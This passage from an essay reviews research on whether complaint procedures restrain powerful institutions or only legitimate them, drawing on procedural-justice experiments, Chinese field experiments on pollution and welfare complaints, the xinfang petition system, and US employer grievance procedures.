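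Neither the worked example nor Thompson's argument allows for that option. Thompson thought that England's rulers had to choose between obeying their own law and ruling openly by force, and that they chose the law because force would have destroyed their self-image. A government that can use force at a distance, through local officials whom it can later blame, may not have to choose. In the example, the ruler's concessions depend on the easiest way to keep people off the streets, so if coercion becomes easier, the ruler will concede less even if the channel's rules stay the same.

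## Experiments on how being heard changes acceptance of a decision

Thompson's argument assumes that people won't keep accepting a procedure that never helps them. Psychologists have tested a similar idea, and in the short run their results go against him. Being heard makes people more willing to accept a decision even when nothing they say can change it, though the effect is smaller. This is the best evidence that a complaint channel can legitimate an institution without restraining it. It is less clear how long the effect lasts, because the experiments mostly involved students, small stakes and a single decision.

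### Control over the hearing and control over the result

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this research in the 1970s by distinguishing two kinds of control. Process control is influence over the evidence and arguments the decision maker hears. Decision control is the power to shape the outcome directly. In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of the next three decades of research, MacCoun (2005) uses the distinction to compare familiar procedures. People who bargain keep both kinds of control. In mediation, they give up some process control but can still refuse a deal. In an ideal adversarial trial, they hand the decision to a judge but keep control of their own case. They have neither kind of control when an inquisitor gathers the evidence and then rules.

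By this measure, mediation gives the farmer who complains to the World Bank more control than compliance review does.

Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine various conflicts and judge several ways of resolving them, described without words such as "lawyer" or "judge". A strong majority thought the adversarial procedure was the fairest. Later researchers found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts, so familiarity probably doesn't explain it. People in Asian countries, however, tended to be split between the adversarial model and mediation.

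Thibaut and Walker argued that people who have to let somebody else decide want to present their own case because it is their next best means of winning. If that were the whole explanation, an institution could gain nothing by listening to people it had already decided to ignore.

### Speaking after the decision

Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this directly in 1990, in an experiment that MacCoun calls remarkable. They gave students a work task and had the experimenter set the workload. Chance determined which of three treatments each student received:

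- Students with no voice had no opportunity to say what a reasonable workload would be.
- Students with a voice before the decision heard a tentative and demanding schedule, gave their opinions, and then heard a final schedule closer to what they had asked for.
- Students with a voice after the decision heard that the schedule was final and would not change, but that the experimenter would welcome their comments. He listened, and then repeated his decision in "a calm and reassuring tone".

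The students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings. But those who spoke afterwards still rated the procedure significantly fairer than those who never spoke, and felt they had more control. The first group had seen the experimenter shift towards their position, so their ratings reflect both the effect of speaking and the effect of influencing the decision. The comparison between the other two groups is the important one for complaint channels, because neither group could influence the decision.

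The higher ratings for control are odd, since the experimenter had told these students that they had none. Other researchers have found that people who speak after a decision often think their words may still affect the outcome, so some of Lind and colleagues' students may not have believed that the decision was final. That would make the result weaker evidence that people value a hearing they know to be useless, but it would do little to ease worries about sham procedures. Lind and colleagues pointed out that a decision maker who hides the fact that people's comments are useless should get an even larger effect than one who admits it.

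People may not need to speak to find a procedure fair. *Action or opportunity* describes an experiment with 100 undergraduates in which the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they found the procedure, but speaking did not. If complaint channels work the same way, an institution can seem fairer to people who know about its channel but never use it.

### Respect or the hope of winning

The leading explanation since the late 1980s has come from the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, who argue that people treat a hearing as information about where they stand in a group. An authority that listens politely shows that it regards them as full members, and people value that whatever the outcome.

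*Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) compares this explanation with Thibaut and Walker's. In the first study, 129 students listed uses for a cardboard box, believing that the more creative half would win $5. Some then wrote about why their ideas deserved to win. The others were told that the experimenters normally asked for such a statement but would skip it this time, and wrote about their home towns instead. Before hearing the results, those who had argued their case were more confident of winning, although giving everyone a say can't increase the number of winners. They also rated the procedure fairer (6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale). But their confidence did not explain their ratings, since students who expected to win were hardly more likely than the rest to call the procedure fair.

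The second study, with 355 people, added a group who were never told that anyone might have a say. Fairness ratings averaged 6.58 among people given a voice, 6.28 among those told nothing about it, and 6.09 among those the experimenter openly refused. Feeling valued explained the difference between having a voice and being refused one, which fits Lind and Tyler's account, but it didn't explain the smaller difference between having a voice and never hearing of the possibility.

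These effects are modest. After participants learned whether they had won, the experimenters asked how they felt about the session and the people running it. Winners averaged 6.17 and losers 5.51. People with a voice averaged 6.02, and the two groups without one averaged 5.77 and 5.70. Winning therefore made at least twice as much difference as being heard when the prize was a chance at a $50 gift certificate.

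### Arbitration in New Jersey and the federal courts

Real disputes give some support to the laboratory results. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to clear a backlog of civil trials by requiring arbitration for car-accident claims of up to $15,000. Either side could reject the outcome in favour of a trial. MacCoun and his colleagues evaluated the program and found that cases took longer to finish, though officials had expected the hearings to save time. Private settlements fell from 92 percent of cases to 45 percent, while the trial rate did not change significantly.

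In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down. MacCoun concludes that they were "voting with their feet" for a hearing that a settlement between lawyers could not give them. That seems right but incomplete, because the state had made arbitration compulsory for cases that did not settle, and some lawyers may have stopped negotiating once a hearing was scheduled. The result also complicates the charge of absorption. New Jersey's easier alternative to court drew people away from settlements rather than trials, mainly because so few cases had reached trial before.

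Lind and colleagues pooled data on people who had gone through similar compulsory but non-binding arbitration in federal courts in nine states, to find what predicted whether they accepted the award or insisted on a trial. The perceived fairness of the procedure had a standardized coefficient of .47, against .20 for the size of the award. A standardized coefficient measures how closely one thing tracks another after allowing for the other factors in the model. Refusing the award would have meant more time in court, so accepting it was more than politeness to an interviewer.

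These figures don't show that a fair hearing matters more than twice as much as money. MacCoun warns against such comparisons because the figures depend on how well researchers measured each factor and how much it varied among the cases. The size of an award is also a crude measure of how well a person did, since $10,000 is generous for a bruise but very little for a broken back. Researchers also didn't randomly assign litigants to fair and unfair hearings, so some may have called their hearing fair because they were content with the award.

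The same problem affects research on legitimacy. Tyler argued that fair procedures make people regard an authority as legitimate, and that they then accept its policies. James Gibson thought that the first step ran the other way, and that people give the benefit of the doubt to the procedures of an institution they already respect. In a 1987 national survey he found a correlation of .42 between perceived fairness and legitimacy and one of .15 between legitimacy and acceptance. Between fairness and acceptance it was only .05. Tyler and a co-author replied that if fairness affects acceptance through legitimacy, the last figure should be the product of the other two:

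.42 × .15 ≈ .06

Gibson found almost exactly that. But the calculation can't show the direction of causation, because the product would be the same if legitimacy caused both of the others. MacCoun thinks the causation almost certainly runs in both directions. If so, people give a respected institution more credit for a poor complaint channel than they give a distrusted institution for a good one.

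### The judge in the empty courtroom

Most procedural justice researchers have presented their findings as good news, since a society that can't give everyone what they want can at least treat them decently. MacCoun agrees but thinks they have neglected the danger. If people care this much about being heard, whoever controls the procedure can give them a hearing instead of what they are owed. Selznick called a similar exchange co-optation, and the experiments suggest why people might accept it.

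MacCoun describes a settlement conference that one of his collaborators attended. The lawyers had agreed on terms without their clients present, but the plaintiff's lawyer doubted that the plaintiff would accept them without a chance to speak in court. So the judge put on a robe, took her to an empty courtroom, and let her tell her story from the witness stand. She then agreed to the settlement. Another time, an insurance executive asked MacCoun how to make his company's meetings with clients more formal so that fewer clients would contest their claims.

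Whether the judge manipulated her depends on what she believed. He deceived her if she thought he was weighing what she said. If she knew the terms were fixed and wanted to speak anyway, he gave her something she valued that the lawyers had overlooked. MacCoun proposes a similar test for deception, comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does. An institution could reduce the risk by telling complainants at the start exactly which decisions they can still affect. The 1990 experiment suggests that this would not remove the risk entirely, because the experimenter had told the students plainly that his decision was final.

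The benefit to the institution can be considerable. Lind and three colleagues interviewed 996 people who had been fired or laid off. How employers treated them at the end was a better predictor of whether they filed a wrongful termination claim than the money they expected to win. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per termination by making sure people felt they had been treated honestly and respectfully. Those savings would come partly from people with no good case and partly from people who had one but decided not to pursue it.

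### When everyone knows that complaints fail

The effect has limits, several of which apply to a channel with a long record of failure. The psychologist Robert Folger described what he called the frustration effect, in which people who were given a say but can see that it had no real influence become more resentful than people who never had one. He and his colleagues also found that other people's opinions of an outcome influence how fair it seems, so a complainant who might have accepted a refusal on her own may reject it after talking to her neighbours.

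In Hildreth and colleagues' second study, losers who had a voice felt better about the experience than losers who did not. Their data therefore do not support their plausible suggestion that empty voice could also backfire through disappointment, because having a say makes people expect to win. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed 45 samples and found a similar pattern, in which a fair procedure matters most to people who did badly. A single loss after a polite hearing thus seems to leave people less angry than a loss without one.

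Being heard probably has a different effect on people who lose repeatedly. Lind and the psychologist Kees van den Bos argue that people use the fairness of a procedure as a clue when they can't tell whether to trust an authority. In their experiments with other colleagues, having a voice made less difference when people already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, knew what others had received, or learned the outcome before learning about the procedure.

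If ten villages complained to a bank about the same resettlement policy, one after another, and all of them lost, the voice effect should shrink from village to village, and the frustration effect might eventually replace it. The first village knows little about the bank and may take an official's courtesy as a good sign, but the tenth would learn almost nothing new from it, because it knows the bank has turned down nine others. On this reading, Thompson was right about the long run only if the villages find out about each other. A bank that kept results confidential, or mostly dealt with first-time complainants, could go on benefiting from the voice effect for much longer.

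This is an extrapolation, because the experiments with van den Bos weakened the voice effect but rarely eliminated it, and none of the experiments described here followed people through a series of failed complaints.

People who lose faith in a procedure also don't necessarily resist it. Tyler and Yuen Huo surveyed Californians about their encounters with legal authorities. Trust in the authority and fair treatment predicted whether people accepted the outcome, with coefficients of .46 and .32, but the coefficients for a direct measure of compliance were only .12 and .06. Tyler and Huo's explanation was that fear of force or punishment can also make people comply. An institution strong enough to enforce its decisions may therefore lose its legitimacy without having to change its conduct.

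Some people's existing beliefs or loyalties make them hard to win over with fair procedures. Linda Skitka and a colleague found that due process affected people's view of a verdict when the evidence was ambiguous. But people who had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent thought a conviction was unfair even when the court had behaved properly. In a survey of union members, fair procedures generally made people more willing to accept a supervisor's decision, but not those who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society. A family that believes the bank had no right to flood its valley, and feels no tie to the bank, resembles both exceptions.

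### Appeals against automated decisions

Companies and public agencies now use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a job, a school place or a benefit. Researchers have started to ask whether a right to appeal makes such decisions seem fairer. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) treats the ability to challenge an automated decision as a form of procedural justice. It argues that researchers should study the effect of explanations together with people's ability to contest the result. That makes sense, since an explanation is of limited use to a rejected applicant who can't act on it.

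*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) concludes from earlier research that human oversight may not by itself make an algorithm's decisions seem fairer. The evidence for this is more limited than the evidence on arbitration, but it agrees with Lind and Tyler's account, since an official who signs off on a score without speaking to the applicant has not shown her any respect.

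*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) uses a conjoint experiment, in which people compare hypothetical options whose features vary at random. It predicts that applicants will value an appeal more when a human is already involved than when AI decides alone. It also predicts that they will value an independent audit for bias less than an appeal, human involvement or the right to opt out, on the grounds that an audit examines the whole system and does not reconsider individual decisions.

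If that hypothesis is right, a company could individualize a structural harm without deceiving anyone, by offering applicants the appeals they most want. An appeal lets one applicant over fifty argue that she deserved a higher mark, but it is less likely than an audit to reveal that the hiring system marks down every applicant over fifty.

Asking people which procedure they would like also doesn't show how they react when they lose. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that people choose the procedure they expect to get them the best result, but afterwards judge it by how well they were treated. A better experiment would be to reject people for something they wanted, let half of them appeal, turn down most of the appeals, and then record who applied again, who warned others and who went to court.

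### What people want after serious harm

Most of this research concerns people who had lost a contest, an argument about workload, or part of a claim for a damaged car, but there is evidence that the effect persists when the stakes are high. MacCoun cites studies in which criminal defendants with long prison sentences were more satisfied when they thought the process had been fair. He also cites a study of very large arbitration cases in which litigants judged procedures much as people with small claims did.

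The closest evidence on grave harm comes from medicine. In one study of mothers who sued after their babies had died or suffered injury, 13 percent complained that doctors would not listen and 32 percent that they would not talk openly. In another study, patients who took legal action wanted greater honesty, an appreciation of how severe their trauma had been, and assurances that lessons had been learned. A sympathetic hearing can provide honesty and appreciation, but learning lessons requires the hospital to change what it does, so even people who care a great deal about being heard may also want the hospital restrained. Neither study included patients who could have sued and chose not to, so it is impossible to say how many lawsuits better listening would have prevented.

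A community below a dam differs from the people in these studies in ways that a larger prize would not reproduce. Its members suffer the harm together and discuss it for years, whereas the experimenters recorded one person's opinion shortly after one decision. The authority is a foreign institution rather than their own university or country's courts. Culture may matter too. People who find it more acceptable for the powerful to be aloof respond less to having a voice, and MacCoun reports that this attitude is more common in China and Mexico than in the United States and Germany.

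Researchers can't ethically flood randomly chosen villages and then let half of them complain. Surveys avoid that problem, but they usually reach people who took part in a procedure and miss those who gave up, moved away or were too frightened to file. A fairness rating also can't show whether someone stopped organizing, since a villager might rate the Panel's investigators highly for courtesy and still join a blockade.

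## Field experiments and observation of complaints to the Chinese state

Two field experiments in China randomly varied how people complained and measured how officials and factories responded, rather than how fair the complainants thought the procedure was. The results are the best causal evidence that complaints can restrain powerful institutions, and they come from a country whose citizens cannot vote out the government. But people who take their own grievances to Beijing have mostly fared much worse than the experiments suggest.

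### Complaints about polluting factories

China's environment ministry makes the country's largest industrial polluters install meters that report their emissions every hour. By January 2020 the system covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than three quarters of China's industrial emissions. Provincial websites published the readings in real time, but about a third of the plants still broke an emission standard at least once in 2019. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) tested whether complaints would make the plants comply better with the standards.

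They randomly assigned every plant to one of three treatments:

- No complaint: when one of these plants broke a standard, the researchers did nothing. About a seventh of the plants were in this control group.
- Public complaint: a volunteer wrote a post on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the local environmental bureau. This group was also about a seventh of the plants.
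- Private complaint: a volunteer sent the bureau a direct message, used the ministry's complaints website or hotline, or telephoned the company. The remaining five sevenths of the plants were in this group.

Public and private complaints had essentially the same content, and the volunteers did not say who they were or which organization had recruited them.

The experiment ran from 6 May to 31 December 2020. Each day an algorithm flagged plants whose average emissions over the previous 24 hours exceeded the standard. Graduate students who did not know each plant's treatment removed false alarms, such as a high reading from a plant that had stopped production. They confirmed 5,366 of the 12,596 apparent violations. The volunteers filed 2,941 complaints, with no more than one a week about the same plant.

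On an average day, 0.94 percent of the control plants broke a standard. Private complaints cut that rate by 24 percent and public complaints by 62 percent. Public complaints also reduced the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2 percent. They reduced chemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in waste water, by 3.7 percent, although that estimate is statistically weaker. Private complaints had no clear effect on either pollutant.

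These averages include the many plants that never broke a standard and so never drew a complaint. The fall in violations came almost entirely from plants that had broken a standard in the seven weeks before the experiment. Buntaine and colleagues found no increase in missing hours or suspiciously low readings, which would have suggested that companies were tampering with their meters instead of cleaning up.

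Compliance probably cost most of these companies little. The researchers accompanied inspectors and saw that almost all large plants already owned the equipment they needed to meet the standards, but sometimes switched it off to save energy. Plants in the public group became much more likely to emit less than 40 percent of the legal limit, rather than settling just under it, as one would expect if they had turned the equipment back on. A complaint that would force a company to buy new equipment, or to close, might meet much more resistance.

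### What a complaint told the regulators

The local bureaus already had the emissions data, so they learned from the volunteers' complaints only that someone was displeased and, when a complaint was posted on Weibo, that other people could see it.

Regulators in Hebei and Jiangsu provinces explained to the researchers that local politicians, who influence their promotion, unofficially tell them not to let enforcement hurt production or jobs. But the politicians and regulators also know that a protest can end a career. A regulator therefore has reason to go easy on an important employer until people complain, and then to get strict.

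To test this explanation, Buntaine and colleagues paid a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the Weibo posts. The other posts attracted fewer than one on average. Regulators replied to about 16 percent of the unpromoted posts, and promotion raised that rate by 6 percentage points, or roughly 40 percent. The average length of replies doubled, and the probability of an on-site investigation rose by nearly 65 percent. The added likes and shares contained no information about sulphur dioxide, so the regulators must have been reacting to the attention.

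Career incentives seem to have mattered too. Buntaine and colleagues compared bureaus whose chiefs were in the last three years of a five-year term, when promotion is closer, with bureaus whose chiefs had just started. Plants under the late-term chiefs were about twice as likely to have broken a standard in the month before the experiment, and public complaints reduced violations there by about three times as much. Ambitious regulators appear to have been laxer than others until the public complained, and then stricter. This evidence is only suggestive, because chiefs were not randomly assigned to career stages.

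Regulators replied to 59 percent of private complaints, nearly four times the rate for ordinary public ones, yet the private complaints did much less to reduce violations. The two reply rates aren't strictly comparable, because plants that kept breaking the rules after a public complaint may have differed from those that kept breaking them after a private one. But regulators can clearly answer most complaints without having much effect on the problems reported. A government that wanted to advertise its responsiveness would probably publish its reply rate, which would have been badly misleading here.

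### Whether the pollution moved elsewhere

Inspectors have limited time, so pressure on one plant might mean less attention to another. To detect this, the researchers varied the share of plants assigned to some kind of complaint. The share was 95 percent in a random 60 percent of prefectures, the level of government below the province, and 70 percent in the rest. If complaints only shifted inspectors' attention between plants, control plants should have polluted more in the prefectures with more complaints.

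Plants in the complaint groups broke standards about 20 percent less often in the 95 percent prefectures than in the 70 percent ones. Air monitors that the companies could not influence also recorded about 3.5 percent less sulphur dioxide in the 95 percent prefectures. Both differences are significant only at the 10 percent level, so they are better evidence that complaints did not backfire than that the complaints had a wider deterrent effect.

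This test covers only a small increase in the regulators' workload. Other citizens filed 271,859 pollution complaints during the same months, and the volunteers' complaints added about 1 percent to that number. The small increase may explain why regulators did not neglect anyone.

Buntaine and colleagues calculate that public complaints about every violation would prevent 51,000 violations a year, if each had the same effect as in the experiment. That seems optimistic. A post on Weibo took a volunteer less than five minutes, and it worked because regulators took it as a sign of wider discontent. Part of the effect may have come from officials mistaking about fifteen volunteers for a larger group of angry citizens. If every violation automatically produced a post, regulators couldn't tell from a post how angry people were, and might stop reacting.

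### Threats in a request for welfare

An earlier experiment tested more directly which kinds of pressure officials respond to. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, posted requests for help on the government websites of 2,103 Chinese counties. The writer was an invented man who said that he and his wife had lost their jobs, that they were supporting a sick mother and a son in school, and that their residential committee had refused them *dibao*, a cash benefit for the poor.

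A quarter of the counties received only this request. In the others, the researchers added one of three statements from the sender. In one, he said that people around him had the same problem and that, if the county could not help, they would work out "what we can do together". In another, he said he would have to report the problem to higher officials. In the third, he said he was a long-standing and loyal member of the Communist Party.

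| What the man added | Counties that replied | Replied where anyone could read it | Replied with detailed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 21% | 18% |
| He and others might act together | 42% | 32% | 25% |
| He would report to higher officials | 40% | 26% | 23% |
| He was a loyal Party member | 36% | 25% | 18% |

Threatening collective action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points, and threatening to complain to higher officials raised it by 8. Expressing loyalty to the Party had no statistically significant effect. If the counties where the researchers could not post are included, the rates are lower but rank in the same order: 31 percent for collective action, 30 for complaining to higher officials, 26 for Party loyalty and 23 for requests with none of these messages, according to China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens*.

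This mild threat worked, even though most people who commented on the draft messages had expected the line about acting together to have no effect. The county also learned from that line that other families had been refused the benefit. Officials may have replied partly because more people needed the answer, and the experiment cannot separate that motive from fear of a protest.

Chen and colleagues think fear played a part, because the threat of collective action made officials more likely to reply in public. A public reply reassures everybody with the same problem, and it takes less work than finding them all. The threat to tell higher officials had a smaller and less certain effect on public replies, perhaps because a county official who might be reported wants to settle the matter without publicizing it.

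If this is right, the same reply can be both help and absorption. The man gets better information about *dibao* because the county does not want him to organize his neighbours. This also complicates the charge of individualization. He did better by presenting his problem as a shared one, but the advice he got was still about one family's application.

The outcome is much weaker than in the pollution experiment, because Chen and colleagues measured only whether officials wrote back and what they wrote. The family did not exist, so nobody could receive money, and some replies only asked for more details or gave a telephone number. A county that answers carefully may also be more willing to pay, but the experiment did not test that.

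The two experiments also had different results when complainants threatened to tell higher officials. Buntaine and colleagues had their volunteers add this threat to some of the private complaints, and it made no clear difference to how regulators responded. This is probably because the ministry already had the emissions readings and a record of every complaint made through its own website and hotline. A county that runs its own web forum has more to hide from its superiors, so a threat to inform them has more effect.

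### Petitioners who go to Beijing

The older and much larger complaint channel is *xinfang*, or "letters and visits". Offices throughout the Chinese government receive petitions and are supposed to get the responsible department to deal with them. The practice goes back to imperial times, when people who could not get justice locally could petition in the capital. Government agencies received more than 10 million petitions in 2003, while the courts handled 6 million cases, according to *Chinese Petitioning System Offers a Dysfunctional Alternative* (2004), an analysis by the CECC, a US government commission on China.

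Very few of the petitioners who reached Beijing had their problems resolved, but the reported figures are inconsistent. Most come from a 2004 survey by Yu Jianrong of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Human Rights Watch reported in 2005 that only three of the 2,000 petitioners he surveyed, or 0.15 percent, had their problems resolved. Elsewhere in the same report, it gave the size of the academy's 2004 survey as 632. New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) cited a survey in which 2 percent of cases were resolved.

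Yu also said that two in 1,000 petitioners received a slip acknowledging their petition, according to a press report in Heidelberg University's *The Chinese Petitioning System* (2005). This is not a success rate, since he added that a slip did not mean anyone had solved the problem.

These surveys also covered people whose cases had already gone badly, since someone whose county returns her land has no reason to petition in Beijing. According to the CECC, two thirds of the Beijing petitioners in one survey had already been to court. In a 2013 survey in 29 provincial capitals, which Chen and colleagues cite, 54.8 percent of residents who had made complaints or suggestions to local government said that it had helped them resolve their problems. The gap between 0.15 and 54.8 percent probably reflects the difficulty of the cases more than any change in the government's attitude. Local governments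 seem to resolve many ordinary problems, so the people who petition in Beijing tend to have the hardest cases and rarely succeed.

Some complainants lose because local officials stop them. China's central government grades local officials against numerical targets, including limits on protests, and ties their pay and promotion to the results. A county official who gets in trouble whenever a resident reaches Beijing can either resolve the grievance or stop the resident from travelling. If the grievance is about land that the county has already sold to a developer, paying for a car and a few guards to stop the resident may be much cheaper than resolving it.

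Carl Minzner, a scholar of Chinese law, argues in *China's Turn Against Law* (2011) that the central government has made this worse by shifting from court trials towards mediation and backing the shift with tougher career and financial incentives for officials. He accepts that mediation sometimes helps the parties and may produce useful local experiments, but argues that its main purpose was to "block citizen petitions from rising toward central officials". This is close to Nader's complaint about coercive harmony, except that in China a person who refuses to cooperate may go to jail.

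Efforts to stop petitioners have ranged from persuasion to violence. Human Rights Watch described critics of officials being beaten, intimidated and kidnapped for petitioning. A speaker at a U.S. Congress roundtable on *xinfang* listed cases in which the authorities had sent petitioners to labour camps, psychiatric institutions and "black jails" (secret, illegal detention centres). Some local governments made rules against "abnormal petitioning". The news site China Digital Times recorded that the central authorities issued guidelines forbidding people to "leapfrog" to a higher level of government.

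More recently, some local authorities have come to rely on the courts. *Stability justice* (2024) uses published judgments and interviews with judges and prosecutors to compare petitioners with other criminal defendants. It concludes that local authorities have gradually replaced violent repression with a covertly biased use of legal rules, and that petitioners accused of threatening social stability are detained longer before trial. Here the law's appearance of fairness helps officials punish people for complaining, whereas Thompson thought that rulers who govern through law have to accept some limits on their power.

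### Why the experiments look better than the petitions

Officials' fear of unrest and of their superiors appears to motivate both the helpful replies and the black jails. Which response a complainant gets probably depends on how hard her request is to grant. A factory can easily turn its equipment back on, and a county can easily answer a question about welfare. Giving back confiscated land is expensive, and the official who has to order it may be the one who took it. Human Rights Watch reported that petitions often end up with the people who committed the original abuse.

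Officials in these experiments also could not retaliate against the complainant, because the Weibo volunteers did not identify themselves and the man who asked for *dibao* did not exist. A real petitioner has an address, a job and relatives that officials can target. Buntaine and colleagues stayed in daily contact with their partner organization and heard of no pressure on anyone, so complaining about factory emissions seems to have been fairly safe in 2020. But these experiments can't show what happens to a named person who complains about the mayor for ten years. They may therefore overstate how much complaints restrain officials when officials have the most to lose.

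### Complaints as information for the ruler

The Chinese government has tolerated a complaint system that embarrasses its own officials partly because it needs to know what they are doing. Lorentzen uses a model to make this argument about small protests. Communist Bulgaria's leaders used complaints in the same way, as a "barometer of public opinion", a phrase from the subtitle of Dimitrov's *What the Party Wanted to Know*. Chen and colleagues see the same logic in Chinese censorship. They cite research that found censors removed posts about real-world collective action but left criticism of the government alone. Criticism helps a ruler find out which counties are badly run.

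Complaint counts are hard to interpret, though. If complaints from a county fall by half, the county may have solved its problems, its residents may have given up, or its officials may have got better at intercepting petitioners at the railway station. When the central government punishes counties for each petition, it gives local officials a reason to suppress the information it wanted. During a surge of petitioning between 2003 and 2006, some local officials bribed staff at the national petition bureau to keep their counties' records clean.

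Beijing's handling of that surge also suggests what it wanted complaints for. Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao had just taken over the leadership, and petitioners came to the capital in large numbers because the new leaders sounded sympathetic. The leaders were fairly accommodating while the petitions exposed their predecessors' failures, but they soon turned to control and suppression, partly because frustrated petitioners had become disruptive.

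Many everyday complaints now go through 12345, Chinese cities' phone line for non-emergency problems. Since 2019, Beijing's city government has sent many of these calls directly to neighbourhood and township offices, and ranked the offices on how many callers they contact, how many problems they solve and how satisfied the callers are. Grading officials on solved problems is better than grading them on the absence of petitions. But district departments often hold the powers needed to fix what people call about, so neighbourhood officials may find it easier to persuade or pressure the caller than the department.

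Software that sorts the calls automatically could counter individualization by grouping calls about the same developer. It could also give the police a list of the most persistent callers. The effect would depend on what each city uses the software for.

In these cases, complaints have mainly restrained companies and local officials, under rules the central government had already made. The ministry set the emission standards, published the readings and told local bureaus to open Weibo accounts, and *dibao* is a national program. The volunteers asked regulators to enforce the standards and never asked whether they were strict enough. The pollution experiment reaches step two of the four-step scale because many individual plants changed their conduct, but not step three, because no rule changed.

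Neither experiment tested whether complaints could change a central policy, so their results don't rule it out. Petitions have occasionally contributed to policy changes, but protesters' demands seem to need a powerful sponsor to reach the central agenda, such as an official mass organization whose head is close to the top leaders. Selznick found a similar pattern at the TVA, where the Farm Bureau got what it wanted but the tenant farmers did not. At the Pubugou dam, tens of thousands of farmers who had lost their land protested low compensation, and their protests may even have hurt their cause.

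The central government may still gain acceptance when complaints restrain other people. Chen and colleagues cite research by Lily Tsai suggesting that rural residents become more supportive of the regime when the government responds well to their requests. If a local regulator makes a steel plant pollute less because he fears a Weibo post, a family living downwind may well credit Beijing for the cleaner air.

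## Statistical studies of employers' internal grievance procedures

The Chinese experiments followed complaints for less than a year. American companies have run internal grievance procedures for decades, so researchers can study workplaces long after they adopted them. They have found little sign that these procedures reduce discrimination, and some evidence that harassment procedures drive women out. But the evidence is less damning than critics often suggest, and it mostly concerns procedures in which a company judges complaints against itself. Union members can often take a grievance to an outsider, which makes a considerable difference.

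### How grievance procedures became a legal defence

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned job discrimination but left employers unsure what they had to do to comply. Many responded by creating court-like grievance procedures for non-union staff, with written complaints, investigations and appeals, though the Act did not require them. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, attributed their spread to a new climate in which arbitrary management looked illegitimate. Employers were more exposed to this pressure if they were large, close to the public sphere, or had a specialized personnel department. That fits her view that they were protecting their reputations, although a large company may also need a formal procedure because its top managers can't know everybody.

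Edelman's 1999 article with Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger, *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation*, explains how the procedures then acquired legal force. Personnel professionals told employers that a grievance procedure would protect them from liability, before there was good evidence that it would. This was the "rational myth", a practice that spreads because it sounds like sensible management. As employers took the advice, judges saw procedures resembling the courts' own in many respectable companies and came to treat them as evidence of compliance, so the advice became true. The law was "endogenous" in the sense that employers had helped to create the standard by which courts judged them.

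The article traces this sequence through personnel journals, a survey of employers and court decisions. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues later studied the last step and argued that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies became symbols of compliance inside organizations and then influenced judges. This is decent evidence about how the law developed, but it can't show whether the judges were wrong to be impressed, because a court opinion records what a judge thought of a procedure, not how well it worked.

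Two Supreme Court rulings in 1998 allow an employer to escape liability for a supervisor's harassment if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct the harassment and the worker unreasonably failed to use its procedure. The defence is not available if the supervisor fired or demoted the worker. A woman who keeps quiet because she fears for her job may now lose her lawsuit for not complaining, so the courts push people into the employer's procedure. The new procedures and training nonetheless seemed like good news for workers as well as companies, as Dobbin and Kalev (2020) recall in *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire*.

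This gives the procedure legitimacy in the eyes of judges, whatever the staff think of it. Thompson argued that a procedure must sometimes be just or people will stop believing in it. A judge who asks only whether the procedure exists removes the pressure on employers to make it just. Under the 1998 rulings, judges can also ask whether the employer took reasonable care.

### One harassment complaint

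Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1991), in *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints*, interviewed the people who handled such complaints at ten large employers in a midwestern state, including a bank, a college, two hospitals and a bottling company. None of the ten employers applied the legal tests for discrimination. The complaint handlers tried to treat people fairly, which most of them took to mean hearing both sides and being consistent.

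At one employer, a worker complained of sexual harassment by a man. The complaint handler asked why the team got on so badly, not whether the man's conduct met the legal definition of harassment, as a court would have. The handler decided that harassment "had nothing to do with it", because the man put everybody down, men and women alike. The handler called the problem "a larger work group issue" and hired a psychologist to teach the group to work together.

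The handler may have been right. American law forbids treating people worse because of their sex, and a man who insults everyone equally may not have broken it. But by treating the complaint as a matter of teamwork instead of rights, the handler left better teamwork as the only possible outcome and ruled out a finding that the man had broken the law and the company was responsible.

The translation is harder to defend in another case, because a disabled employee's right to reasonable accommodation does not depend on how badly the employer treats everybody else. The employee had asked for an adjustment at work through the proper channels, and management had not dealt with the request in time. The handler concluded that managers had assigned work poorly to everyone in the area, and that the disabled employee was just an extreme example.

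*Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), the published version of the interview study, describes this as recasting discrimination claims as "typical managerial problems". That description is more accurate than the usual charge that handlers individualize complaints. Some handlers attributed complaints to a personality clash or the complainant's private troubles, but in both of the cases above the handler found a problem larger than one person, and in the first the employer tried to fix it for the whole group. The process still dropped the idea that the complainant had a right that other people could claim too.

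Secrecy had the same effect. Eight of the ten employers kept complaints confidential, by policy or in practice. One fired a man for sexual harassment and told employees only that he no longer worked there. The firing was a serious sanction and stopped him, but the other employees did not learn what the company would punish. None of the ten employers ever paid a complainant money.

Still, courts compare less well with these procedures than critics of the procedures might like. Edelman and colleagues cite research in which plaintiffs won 21 percent of job discrimination cases in federal district courts between 1978 and 1985. Internal cases usually ended within two weeks or two months and cost the worker nothing. Two of the complaint handlers acted as though the employer had to prove its innocence.

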